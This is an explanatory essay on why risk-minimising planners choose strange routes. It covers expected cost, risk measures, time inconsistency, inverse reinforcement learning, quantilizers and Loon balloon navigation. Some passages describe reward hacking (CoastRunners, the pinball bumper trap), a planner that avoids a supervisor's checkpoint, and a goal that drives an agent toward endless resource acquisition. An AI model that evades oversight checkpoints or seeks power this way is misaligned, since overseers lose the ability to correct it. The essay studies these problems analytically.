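# Why risk-minimising AI systems take unexpected routes, and how people can check them

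## How an optimiser chooses a route, and what can make a step look strange

An optimiser is a procedure, learned or programmed, that searches for the plan that scores best on a stated objective. Engineers use optimisers to steer high-altitude balloons, to decide when a cockpit display should tell a pilot to climb, to lay out circuits and to plan drives for Mars rovers. Often the objective is to minimise a risk, such as the chance of a collision or of losing the vehicle. No person would have drawn up some of the resulting plans, such as those in which a balloon zigzags or a vehicle sets off away from its destination. An overseer, the person or system that approves, scores or rejects the optimiser's actions, then has to work out whether the odd step is a mistake or a good idea that people had missed.

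This is hard because the step usually scores best in the system's own calculations either way. A small example that can be worked out by hand shows how that happens.

### Two routes and the price of a loss

Suppose a delivery vehicle can reach its destination in two ways. The direct route takes 10 minutes and carries a 1% chance of losing the vehicle. A detour takes 14 minutes and carries a 0.2% chance. To compare them an optimiser needs an objective, also called a cost function: a rule that gives every outcome a number. Time is already a number. Somebody has to say how bad a loss is in the same units, so let a loss count as L minutes. Each route then has an expected cost, the average over its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

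expected cost = minutes + (chance of loss × L)

(This charges the full driving time even to a trip that ends in a loss, which is a simplification.)

| A loss counts as | Direct route | Detour | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 minutes | 14 | 14.8 | direct |
| 500 minutes | 15 | 15 | tie |
| 1,000 minutes | 20 | 16 | detour |

Only L changes from row to row, and its value is a judgement people make. Taking the average is also a judgement, because other risk measures, such as conditional value at risk (the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes), can rank the same routes differently.

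### Working backwards

Real routes have many steps, and the number of possible routes grows far too fast for a computer to score every complete route. Dynamic programming avoids this by working backwards from the destination. At each point, it calculates the remaining total, which is the minutes still to come plus L times the risk still to come. Say the detour begins with a four-minute drive to a junction in the wrong direction, and the remaining 10 minutes carry all of its 0.2% risk. Let L be 1,000. The remaining total is 0 at the destination and 10 + 0.002 × 1,000 = 12 at the junction. From the depot, going straight gives 20, while going through the junction gives 4 + 12 = 16. The depot's remaining total is the lower figure, 16.

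Those figures (0, 12 and 16) are the value function: the estimated total future cost from each situation onward. In symbols, with *c* for the immediate cost of an action and *P* for the probability of each situation that may follow it:

V(situation) = the lowest, over all available actions, of [ c + sum of P(next situation) × V(next situation) ]

Once the value function exists, the optimiser only has to compare the actions one step ahead in each situation and take the one with the lowest estimated total, because the value function already accounts for later consequences. The resulting rule for what to do in each situation is called the policy. Here it is "at the depot, drive to the junction; at the junction, drive to the destination". A bystander sees the vehicle drive away from its destination for four minutes, but the estimated total for this route is 16, against 20 for the alternative.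 A locally justified step is an action like this one, which has the best estimated future of those available, according to the system's own model and objective.

(Much of the research literature speaks of rewards, which a system maximises, where this example has costs. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed.)

### Programmed planners and learned policies

A programmed planner does this calculation explicitly. People write the objective and write or estimate the model of the world, and the program works out the values. An engineer can inspect the program and find the 1%, the 0.2% and the 1,000.

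In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a program learns a policy by trying actions, collecting rewards or penalties, and adjusting towards the actions that turned out well. The result is often a neural network that takes in a situation and outputs an action, without storing a list of compared routes. Training concentrates on common situations, so a policy that does well on average can still choose badly in situations that were rare in training.

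The two kinds are less distinct than this suggests. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. Nobody had given the network an explicit model of the puzzle. The researchers trained linear probes, very small classifiers that read the network's internal activity, to predict for each square whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes that received only the board. Across the whole board, their predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets, and the paths changed as the network computed. In one level the internal plan first followed an appealing short route, then dropped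 it as infeasible and settled on a longer one. The researchers could also steer the network's behaviour by altering its internal plan.

A learned policy can therefore contain something like a planner. In that level, an observer who watched only the moves would have seen a route that looked needlessly long, and no sign of the short one that could not work. Finding the short route in the network took access to its internals and a good guess about which concepts to look for. Even then, the decoded plans often had flaws, such as a missing step, and the evidence comes from one network playing one game.

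### Four explanations of a strange step

In the earlier example of the vehicle driving away from its destination, L is 1,000. The observer believes the direct route has only a 0.1% chance of loss, which would give it a cost of 11, compared with 16 for the detour, so the detour looks foolish. At least four things could explain the vehicle's choice.

The system may have information that the observer lacks. For example, a sensor has reported ice on a bridge along the direct route, and the true figure is 1%. The detour is the right choice, and the observer would probably agree after seeing the report.

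The system's model of the world may be wrong. Suppose it uses the same 1%, but that figure comes from last winter's records and the bridge is now dry. Its calculation doesn't change, so it still scores the bridge at 20 and the detour at 16. With the correct risk, the bridge would score 11, so the detour wastes five minutes.

A step may also look strange because it has no effect on the objective. Suppose the objective leaves out time. The score to minimise is then the chance of loss multiplied by L, and a 60-minute route with a 0.19% chance of loss beats the 14-minute detour with its 0.20%, whatever L is. (With time counted, the hour-long route would win only if a loss counted as more than 460,000 minutes, which is over ten months.) A harmless extra loop around a car park wouldn't change the score, so an optimiser may return the route with or without it, depending on something as arbitrary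 as the order in which it tried them. The loop is an ornamental feature, a part that can be removed without making the solution worse on the stated objective. People can test whether a part is ornamental by removing it and scoring the route again.

The last possibility is that the objective is wrong. It counts a lost vehicle as 1,000 minutes, but this vehicle is cheap and its owners would count it as 400. With that figure, the direct route comes to 14 minutes and the detour to 14.8, so the direct route is better. Worse cases arise when the objective scores something that usually accompanies what people want but isn't the same thing. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a well-known example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which a learning system never finished the course because a bug let it get a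 high score by crashing round in circles.

Whether an objective's indifference counts as an error depends on what people care about. Leaving out time is a mistake if a customer is waiting for the parcel, but not if nobody minds the loop around the car park. The distinction is still useful because an indifferent objective often produces steps that are odd but harmless, and an overseer who treats every oddity as a fault will spend a lot of effort on them.

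Under all four explanations, the step is locally justified, which limits what an overseer can learn from the system's expected costs. The system would report the same figures, 20 for the direct route and 16 for the detour, whether it had better information, used a wrong model or weighted a loss too heavily.

### How many runs it takes to tell

One safe trip is almost no evidence that the vehicle chose a safer route, since 99% of trips on the direct route also end safely. Even 100 trips on the direct route have a 37% chance of all ending safely.

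Large differences can be detected with enough runs. Distinguishing a 1% loss rate from a 0.2% one takes about 1,460 runs on each route, under the usual conventions of a 5% significance level (the chance of reporting a difference that does not exist) and 80% power (the chance of detecting one that does). To show that a single route's loss rate is below 0.2%, an overseer needs about 1,500 runs without any loss. This follows from the "rule of three", which says that if an event has not happened in n trials, its rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Even a route with a true loss rate of 0.1%, half the limit, would pass this test only about 22% of the time.

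Small differences are another matter. The number of runs per route for comparing two loss rates p₁ and p₂ is roughly

n = 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 comes from the two conventions above. For 0.19% against 0.20% the bottom of the fraction is one hundred-millionth, and n comes to about 3 million runs on each route. One vehicle repeating the hour-long route would need some 350 years. The trial would also cost roughly 5,800 vehicles on one route and 6,100 on the other. An optimiser takes an hour-long way round for a hundredth of a percentage point only when its objective puts an enormous price on a loss or none on time, so some of the oddest-looking routes rest on exactly the differences that outcomes are worst at revealing.

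Makers of driverless cars have faced the same arithmetic for a decade. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Kalra and Paddock started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. The number of failure-free miles needed is ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where C is the confidence wanted and R is the chance of getting through one mile without a failure. At 95% confidence, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Showing that the fleet is 20% better, with 80% power, would take about 11 billion miles and some 500 years, and showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock point out that these numbers are optimistic. The calculations treat the human death rate as exactly known,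 but it is an estimate and has been falling (it was 1.73 in 1994), and comparing two uncertain rates takes more miles.

Fleets have since driven some of that distance. Quartz (2026), citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes. A difference that large can be detected after relatively few miles, but it is much harder to detect in a single city. Waymo (2026) calculated that human drivers covering its 5.4 million Atlanta miles would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. At that rate, chance alone would produce zero such crashes about 30% of the time, so a record of zero would prove very little. Waymo does report statistically significant reductions in Atlanta in injury crashes overall and in crashes that set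 off an airbag, both of which are more common.

More runs help only if they include the situations that could trigger faults. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) did a similar calculation for New York taxis, which had one critical crash per 134 million miles. Using the rule of three again, they found that a vehicle would need 401 million crash-free miles to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. They noted that this assumes the test miles are representative and that faults occur independently and at random. Software faults often don't, because the same unusual situation can trigger the same wrong action every time. If testing never included that situation, the mileage is no evidence of how the system will handle it. Simulation makes many more runs practical, but Koopman and Wagner ask whether simulated driving is accurate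 enough. If the simulator shares the planner's mistaken 1%, three million simulated trips will appear to confirm that figure.

### What behaviour leaves open about the objective

If the overseer had unlimited, representative runs, they would know the loss rates and could tell whether a strange step came from better information or a wrong model. They still couldn't tell from the loss rates what objective the system was pursuing.

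If a vehicle always takes the detour and its model is right, we can infer that L is above 500, but not whether it is 1,000 or 100,000. Researchers study this difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explain why the answer is not unique. A constant reward, the purest form of the indifferent objective, makes every behaviour optimal, including the one observed. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number changes no choice. The same behaviour can also be optimal under two rewards that differ in substance, as with the two values of L. More observation of the same kind may not help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), found that several reward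 functions often fit even infinite data equally well.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a precise form of the ambiguity that remains even when we know how the world works. We can assign any number to each situation, add that number to the reward for leaving the situation, and subtract the (discounted) number of the next situation, all without changing the policy. In the two-route example, this is like adding three minutes for entering the junction and subtracting them on the way out. The first step of the detour now counts as 7 instead of 4, but the total is still 16 and the vehicle still takes the detour, so nobody could tell the two objectives apart by watching it.

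All of that assumes a competent optimiser, an assumption Armstrong and Mindermann drop. They treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and may do so badly. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. For example, a good planner rewarded for avoiding losses takes the same detour as a perfectly bad planner rewarded for incurring them. Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because the perverse pairs are about as simple as the sensible ones, and some degenerate pairs are simpler. Their paper is about inferring what humans want, and they conclude that observers need assumptions that no observation supplies.

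Machines are easier to check in one respect, because people can interfere with them. An overseer can lengthen the detour a little at a time and note when the vehicle stops taking it. With L at 1,000, that happens at 18 minutes, and the overseer can calculate L from this, provided the system's model uses the 1% and 0.2% figures. If it doesn't, the result is ambiguous again. A system that counts a loss as 10,000 minutes and puts the gap between the routes at 0.08 percentage points also switches at 18 minutes, so a wrong objective and a wrong model can offset each other and leave the behaviour unchanged. An overseer can resolve this for a programmed planner by reading both numbers from the code, but a learned policy may contain no such numbers. Engineers know the objective they trained it on, but that doesn't tell them whether its choices still serve that objective in an unfamiliar situation.

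### Verification and validation

To check a plan, engineers start from a specification, a precise statement of what the plan must achieve. They check whether the plan meets the specification (verification) and whether the specification describes what people want (validation).

If the specification is "reach the destination with a chance of loss below 0.3%", the detour passes verification at 0.2%. The hour-long route also passes, with or without a loop around the car park. If the customer wanted the parcel within 20 minutes, the specification is at fault, and verifying routes against it won't reveal that. The Stanford AI Lab considers a complete set of realistic and safe requirements necessary for the safety of autonomous systems, and gives the example of a model that encodes commonsense rules of driving. *Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2019) describes validation as the key challenge.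 That seems right for the wrong objective and the indifferent one, where the problem is something people care about but never wrote down.

A wrong model is harder to deal with, because verification can miss it too. Somebody has to calculate the 0.2% from a description of the roads. If the verifier uses the planner's description, the check repeats any error in it, and the plan passes. Catching the error requires a second, independent description or a measurement of the road itself.

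## How the measure of risk changes the route

Two planners can have the same accurate model of the road and treat a given loss as equally bad, yet choose different routes because they measure risk differently. An engineer who checks their models will find no error in either.

### Two walkers beside a cliff

A small grid world in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows how little it takes to move a route. It has 4 rows of 12 squares in Weatherwax's *LEARN_CW_Script* (2007), a program that reproduces the exercise. The start is in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each move up, down, left or right costs 1. Stepping off the cliff costs 100 and puts the walker back at the start. (The textbook counts these as rewards of −1 and −100.)

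Sutton and Barto compare two learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a table of estimates, Q(situation, action), for the total future cost of taking an action and carrying on from there. Both usually take the action with the lowest estimate, but with probability ε = 0.1 they pick a direction at random, so that they keep trying alternatives. With four directions, any particular wrong move comes up 2.5% of the time. After each move, the method shifts its old estimate part of the way towards a target, and only the target differs:

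Q-learning: target = cost of the move + lowest estimate among the actions available next

Sarsa: target = cost of the move + estimate for the action the walker actually takes next

Suppose the walker steps right onto a square above the cliff, six moves from the goal. Once Q-learning's estimates have settled, its target is 1 + 6 = 7, because continuing along the edge has the lowest estimate. Falls from that square don't change the target, however often they happen, because stepping off never has the lowest estimate. Sarsa's target is often much the same, but 2.5% of the time the next action is the step off the edge. That step brings a penalty of 100 and returns the walker to the start, at least 13 moves from the goal, so the target is at least 114. On average, these falls raise Sarsa's target by about 2.7 for each square along the edge.

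A walker who crosses all ten squares has about a 22% chance of falling. The edge route takes 13 moves, and a route one or two rows higher takes 15 or 17. The penalty for a few extra moves is small compared with the penalty from falls, so Sarsa learns the longer path through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning learns the values of the edge path, but it keeps exploring while it walks there, so it sometimes falls and does worse than Sarsa during training. Sutton and Barto add that both methods would converge on the edge path if the experimenter gradually reduced ε. By the arithmetic above, the edge route has the lower expected penalty only when ε is below about 0.8%.

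Q-learning and Sarsa both minimise expected total penalty, and neither has a separate term for risk. Sarsa takes the more cautious-looking path because it assumes a different future. Q-learning's estimates are for a walker who never makes a random move again, while Sarsa's are for one who keeps making them at the training rate. Whether the detour is sensible therefore depends on what happens after training. If engineers switch exploration off, Sarsa's walker wastes at least two moves on every trip guarding against random moves that no longer occur. If the real ground is slippery, Q-learning's walker is more likely to fall because its path follows the cliff edge.

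### Putting a number on risk

Other planners change the measure of risk. Suppose a vehicle's route is clear half the time, with no penalty. The other half of the time, the vehicle meets an obstacle and has two options. Option A always adds a penalty of 10. Option B adds no penalty with probability 0.6 and a penalty of 20 with probability 0.4. Before the vehicle leaves the depot, a plan to use A therefore has a 0.5 probability of a penalty of 10, and a plan to use B has a 0.2 probability of a penalty of 20.

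Write Z for the uncertain cost. The expected loss is its average, E[Z]. The worst case is max Z, the largest cost that can occur, however unlikely. A chance constraint is a cap on the probability of failure:

P(Z > b) ≤ α

A planner can limit the probability that a plan's cost exceeds a budget b to at most α, the highest probability of failure people will accept. It then minimises something else, such as time, among the plans that meet this limit. A planner can also fix α and find the smallest b that a plan will stay within with probability at least 1 − α. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (2014) calls this a quantile query, and in finance the resulting budget is called the value at risk.

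Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, give a formula that a computer can minimise directly:

CVaR(Z) = the lowest, over all numbers t, of [ t + E[max(Z − t, 0)] / α ]

For plan B and the worst half of outcomes, the lowest value comes at t = 0. The average excess over 0 is 0.2 × 20 = 4, and dividing by 0.5 gives 8. Averaging the worst half directly gives the same result, since it consists of the 20% of trips that cost 20 and another 30% that cost nothing.

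| Measure, applied at the depot | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 5 | 4 | B |
| Worst case | 10 | 20 | A |
| Chance of a cost above 15 | 0% | 20% | a 10% cap rules out B, a 25% cap allows both |
| CVaR, worst half | 10 | 8 | B |
| CVaR, worst fifth | 10 | 20 | A |

CVaR equals the expected loss when α is 100% and the worst-case loss when α is very small. In this example, the option with the lowest CVaR changes from B to A when α falls below 40%.

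Each measure has blind spots, and an optimiser's route can look odd because of them. With a 25% cap on costs above 15, plan B is acceptable, and it would still be acceptable if the 20 became 20,000. A planner also gets no credit for staying well below a cap, so it will use up the allowance whenever that saves a minute. CVaR and the worst case ignore differences among the good outcomes. Under plan A the obstacle accounts for the whole worst half, so the vehicle could waste 9 minutes on every clear trip and its worst-half CVaR would still be 10. (A Go program that maximises only its chance of winning is indifferent to the margin in the same way.)

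CVaR is also very sensitive to rare disasters in the model. Shapiro and Li prove that an arbitrarily small change to the probabilities can change CVaR by any amount, if it adds a large enough loss. Suppose plan A also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of an extra loss of 1,000,000. The expected loss would rise from 5 to about 105 and the CVaR for the worst 5% from 10 to about 2,010, while the value at risk at the same level would stay at 10. Some researchers count this sensitivity as an advantage, because a measure of risk ought to respond to large losses. But it also means the route can depend on a probability nobody has measured. By the rule of three, an overseer would need 30,000 trips without the disaster to show that its rate is below 1 in 10,000.

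### A plan that looks wrong halfway

Suppose the vehicle's owners choose the worst-half CVaR. At the depot, the planner picks plan B because its score of 8 is lower than A's 10, and a supervisor approves it. The vehicle then meets the obstacle, and the supervisor applies the same rule again. A still scores 10, but the worst half of B's outcomes now consists of the 40% that cost 20 and another 10% that cost nothing. These average 16, so the rule now favours A.

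The vehicle is working correctly. The plan allowed for the obstacle, and the model and the costs are the same as before. This reversal, called time inconsistency, happens because "the worst half" covers different outcomes at the depot and at the obstacle. At the depot, it covered the whole obstacle branch, so the rule compared the averages there, 10 and 8. At the obstacle, it covers only half of that branch, which is a quarter of what could have happened as seen from the depot. A worst-quarter CVaR calculated at the depot gives the supervisor's figures, 10 and 16, so the supervisor is applying a stricter rule under the same name.

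The same problem arises if the worst half is replaced by any worst fraction between 40% and 80%. B has the lower CVaR at the depot, but A has the lower CVaR at the obstacle. Chance constraints have this problem too. If the chance of a cost above 15 is capped at 25%, B is allowed at the depot, where its chance is 20%, but not at the obstacle, where its chance is 40%.

This gives a supervisor who checks midway another explanation for a strange step, besides those in the previous section. The system has no extra information here, its model is right, and its objective is the one the supervisor approved. Stopping it would make the results worse by the supervisor's own original standard. If the supervisor always overrules B at the obstacle, the average cost of a trip rises from 4 to 5, and the average over the worst half of trips rises from 8 to 10.

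A planner whose model includes the supervisor's veto can also choose a route that avoids the checkpoint. At the depot, a route that passes the checkpoint scores 10, while one that avoids it scores 9, even with an extra penalty of 1. The planner would pick the second route because its score is lower, and a person watching would reasonably take this for an attempt to escape oversight. The supervisor can prevent this by judging the midway choice by the standard that the original approval implied, which here is the plain average over the obstacle branch. To do so, the supervisor needs a record of how the planner weighted each branch at the outset, because the vehicle's position alone does not show this.

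### Applying the rule at every step

The alternative is to build the midway check into the plan from the start. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) defines time consistency roughly as the condition that if two streams of costs are identical today, and the first is no riskier than the second from tomorrow onward, then the first is also no riskier when assessed today. Worst-half CVaR breaks this condition. A is less risky at the obstacle and the clear trips are identical, but the measure rates B as less risky at the depot.

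Andrzej Ruszczyński, who works on optimisation under risk, worked out the consequences for dynamic programming in 2010. As *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures* (2015) recounts, he proved that a time-consistent measure can be written in a nested form, with a one-step risk measure inside another, and so on to the end of the plan. The value function from the previous section needs only one change. Where it averaged over the situations that may come next, it now applies a one-step risk measure ρ:

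V(situation) = the lowest, over all available actions, of [ c + ρ(V(next situation)) ]

In the example, the planner evaluates the obstacle first. The worst-half rule gives 10 for A and 16 for B, so the planner picks A and records the value 10. It then evaluates the depot, where the value is 0 or 10 with equal probability, so the worst half is again 10. It leaves the depot planning to use A and still picks A at the obstacle. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) gives general conditions under which a policy found this way does not change over time.

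The drawback of the nested rule is that its caution compounds across stages. Suppose a trip has ten stages, each of which independently adds a penalty of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The expected total is 5, and the average over the worst half of trips is about 6.2. The nested rule instead averages the worst half of outcomes at each stage, which gives 1 every time and a total of 10. That total occurs on only one trip in 1,024. A planner that uses this rule would accept a detour with a fixed penalty of 9.9 to avoid a trip that averages 5. The detour is the best choice by the planner's objective, but an owner who asked for protection against the worst half of trips would be right to call it excessive.

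Choosing a different one-step rule cannot fix this either. Shapiro and Li report that among coherent measures (those that satisfy four standard axioms) that depend only on the probabilities of the costs, only the expected loss and the worst case equal their own nested versions. This matches the example, where the expected loss favours B at both points and the worst case favours A at both. Owners who want a measure between these two must either keep the one they care about and accept reversals, or use a nested measure whose total is harder to interpret.

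Engineers often use the nested measure because they can compute it. *Practicality of Nested Risk Measures for Dynamic Electric Vehicle Charging* (2016) openly uses it as a substitute for a preferred model that could not be solved. Measures of the total cost are hard to optimise because the best action may depend on both the current situation and how much the trip has cost so far. Learning makes this harder. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (2025) proves an upper bound on how much a learner loses before it finds a good policy, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. A learner may do far better in practice, but the bound guarantees little for long routes.

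Shapiro and Li also show that, under mild conditions, they can construct midway rules that make a policy time consistent, as long as no other policy beats it in every case. Plan B, for instance, becomes consistent if the rule at the obstacle is the plain average. A developer who may choose the midway rule after seeing the plan can therefore defend almost any plan as consistent, so the supervisor should have the rule in writing before the vehicle leaves.

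### Why a system might never stop checking

So far every action has had a downside of its own. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the case where actions have none. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it always gains more by becoming more certain that there are really ten than by stopping. Better sensors, more computers and defences against interference would all increase its certainty. On this argument, even a modest goal can lead to an unlimited demand for resources.

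Suppose a finished job has a 1% chance of containing a mistake, a mistake counts as 1,000 minutes, and each check finds and corrects 90% of the remaining mistakes. The first check improves the score by 0.01 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 9 minutes, the second by 0.9 and the third by 0.09. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so if the objective counts only the risk of a mistake, another check always scores better than stopping.

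A risk-minimising system has a permanent reason to keep checking only if each check can find something new. If every check uses the same faulty sensor, the tenth will repeat the error of the first and add nothing, so the system is indifferent between checking and stopping. A deadline can also remove the reason to continue. If the objective is to have the parcel delivered by noon, nothing the system does at one o'clock can affect the score. "As soon as possible" doesn't set such a limit, because the system can go on confirming the delivery after the parcel has arrived.

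A system that keeps checking its work would go on to seek endless resources only if it had actions available that acquire them. A navigation program that can only set speed and direction has none. Acquiring the resources must also be safe by the system's own objective. In the example, the chance of a mistake after four checks is one in a million, so seizing a data centre to run a fifth would have to carry less than a one in a million chance of provoking somebody into undoing the job. That seems very unlikely for most systems, but it is more plausible for a system so powerful that nobody could stop it.

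In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney reaches a similar view after formally analysing the wider claim that agents with many different goals would all seek power. He finds some truth in the claim but thinks it may predict little, because we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) takes a more sceptical view and argues that none of the leading defences establishes the claim in a form strong enough to support fears of human extinction or disempowerment. Neither conclusion removes the narrower problem that an objective that penalises only failure gives a system a reason to keep checking for as long as checks are informative and carry no penalty. Designers can avoid this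 with little downside.

### Putting a price on effort and side effects

The simplest remedy is to count effort as a loss. If each check takes one minute, the system in the example stops after one check, which saves 9 minutes, because a second would save only 0.9. Even if a mistake counts as 1,000,000 minutes, a thousand times as much as before, the system stops after four checks, because each check removes most of the remaining risk.

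The penalty has to cover everything the system can use. If the objective counts the vehicle's own minutes but not those of other machines, the system can use the other machines without penalty, and the original argument applies to them.

A designer might instead set a threshold and count the job as done once the chance of a mistake is 0.1% or less. The system then has no reason to reduce the risk further, but nothing in the objective makes it stop. Checking once and taking over a data centre can both meet the threshold, and the objective ranks them equally. *New paper* (2015), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, also warns that a system designed to settle for "good enough" might build a second system that maximises, since that is a very effective way to meet the threshold.

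Side-effect penalties charge for changes to the world that the task didn't call for:

score to minimise = expected cost + λ × (difference the plan makes to everything else)

People have to choose the weight λ, just as they have to choose how heavily to weigh a loss. They also have to choose a baseline for measuring the difference. If the baseline is the state of the world at the start, other people's actions count as changes too, and the system improves its score by preventing them. Comparing with what would have happened if the system had done nothing avoids this, but it penalises welcome consequences. When a vehicle delivers medicine and the patient recovers, the recovery counts as a side effect unless somebody wrote it into the objective. The measure of difference must also cover the things people care about, yet the penalty was added because the objective left some of those things out.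 Such a penalty seems most useful against large and obvious changes, such as taking over a data centre, because almost any reasonable measure would register them.

### Choosing from plans that people might have made

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a different remedy that keeps the objective but limits how hard the system optimises it. Her quantilizer starts from a baseline probability distribution over plans, such as the plans people would draw up for the same task. It ranks these plans by the objective, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random, weighted by the baseline probabilities.

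Suppose the baseline contains 1,000 plans, and one of them scores best by exploiting a flaw in the objective but does serious harm. An ordinary optimiser restricted to the same plans chooses it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the best 100 plans, so it chooses the harmful one 1 time in 100.

The general bound follows in two steps. Keeping only a fraction q of the baseline and rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1 multiplies the probability of any plan by at most 1/q. If harm is never negative, multiplying each plan's probability by its harm and adding up gives

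expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the baseline

This bound holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful or why. MIRI also reports Taylor's result that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that respect such a bound. Quantilizing is also one answer to the worry about building a maximiser. If people would hardly ever build one, the baseline gives that plan very little weight, and the quantilizer can raise that weight by at most a factor of 1/q.

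The bound offers little protection if the people who supplied the baseline plans often make a harmful mistake, because the quantilizer may make it up to 1/q times as often. A baseline that treats all outcomes as equally likely is also a poor choice. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends its results on power-seeking to quantilizers with this baseline, so selecting at random from the top fraction is not enough to prevent power-seeking.

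In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019), Carey considers objectives that can omit good effects as well as bad ones. For example, an objective might count only speed, when some drivers are slow because they stop to help people. Taking the fastest tenth then discards the helpful drivers along with the clumsy ones. Carey proves that if there is no limit to how good or bad the omitted effects can be, only imitating the baseline has any guarantee. If the losses are limited but the gains aren't, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation, and a quantilizer's is worse.

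He also tried the method on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed objective. One rewarded a car in a valley for being far to the right, when the real aim was to finish quickly. Another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. The third used the score in a pinball game, which a player can inflate by trapping the ball between two bumpers. People supplied 901 demonstrations for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball. In all three tasks, the full optimisers scored well on the flawed objective but badly on the real one, where the quantilizers outperformed them. The strictest quantilizer (q = 0.01) clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the car and pinball tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is true of the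 optimisers, but true of imitation in only one of the three tasks.

Repetition also weakens the method, and MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. If a system quantilizes ten successive steps separately with q = 0.1, each step can make a harmful sequence 10 times as likely, so the upper bound on the whole route's harm is ten billion times the baseline's. A designer can avoid this by ranking complete routes and drawing once, but this requires a baseline of complete routes.

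The bound also limits how often a quantilizer picks good routes that people would rarely draw. A quantilizer never selects a plan that has zero probability under the baseline, so it can't pick a route that no person would have drawn, however good that route is. If one person in 1,000 would have drawn it, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 will pick it 1 time in 100, as often as it picks the harmful plan.

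## Internet balloons that zigzagged and waited

In the second half of the 2010s, navigation software regularly flew balloons along routes that no person would have planned. The balloons belonged to Loon, a project of Google's parent company Alphabet that began tests in 2011 and closed in 2021. Each balloon carried the equipment of a mobile phone mast about 20 km up, to serve people with poor or no coverage.

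Most Loon balloons had no propeller and could only go up or down. A solar-powered pump pushed air into the balloon to make it heavier and sink, and released air to make it rise. Winds at different altitudes blow in different directions, so a balloon changed course by changing altitude. *Loon Library* (Alexander, Alvidrez and colleagues, 2021), the technical record the team published when the project ended, reports that crossing the full range of altitudes took two to four hours. Sinking used a lot of power and rising used almost none.

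### A map of travel times

The software needed wind data for the route, but forecasts for the stratosphere are poor. Loon's main forecast was off by an average of about 4.5 metres per second for current winds and about 7 metres per second for winds ten days ahead. Each balloon also measured the wind it was drifting in. The software blended these measurements into the forecast, which cut the error for current winds by more than 75%. It also estimated how reliable its wind estimates were at each place and altitude.

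A program called Cartographer then mapped how many days a balloon at each location in the world would need to reach the target. It divided the globe into cells, simulated six hours of drift from each cell at a range of altitudes, and recorded where the balloon might end up. From these results it calculated each cell's shortest travel time by working backwards from the target, as in the two-route example. A separate steering program looked for winds that would carry the balloon towards cells with shorter travel times. Cartographer made new maps with each new forecast, every 12 hours.

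A small example shows why the lowest number can lie in the wrong direction. Suppose the target is 600 km to the east. At one altitude a wind blows straight towards it at 10 km/h, so the direct trip takes 60 hours. The other winds allow a longer route:

| Leg | Distance | Wind speed | Hours | Time to target when the leg starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South-west (150 km west, 200 km south) | 250 km | 25 km/h | 10 | 35 |
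| East | 750 km | 50 km/h | 15 | 25 |
| North | 200 km | 20 km/h | 10 | 10 |

The long route takes 35 hours. Even if the balloon lost four hours at each of three changes of altitude, it would arrive after 47 hours. But ten hours into the trip it is 776 km from the target, when a balloon on the direct route would be only 500 km away. It stays farther away than the direct balloon for the first 17.5 hours, half the journey. Anyone watching the distance during that time would think the route was a mistake, even though the travel time on the map was falling steadily.

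But the travel time depends on how accurate the forecast is. If the fast eastward wind is 4.5 metres per second (about 16 km/h) weaker than forecast, the trip takes 42 hours and the detour is still the better choice. If the last wind is weaker by that amount instead, it blows at only 4 km/h, so the final leg takes 50 hours and the whole trip takes 75.

### The zigzag that engineers overrode

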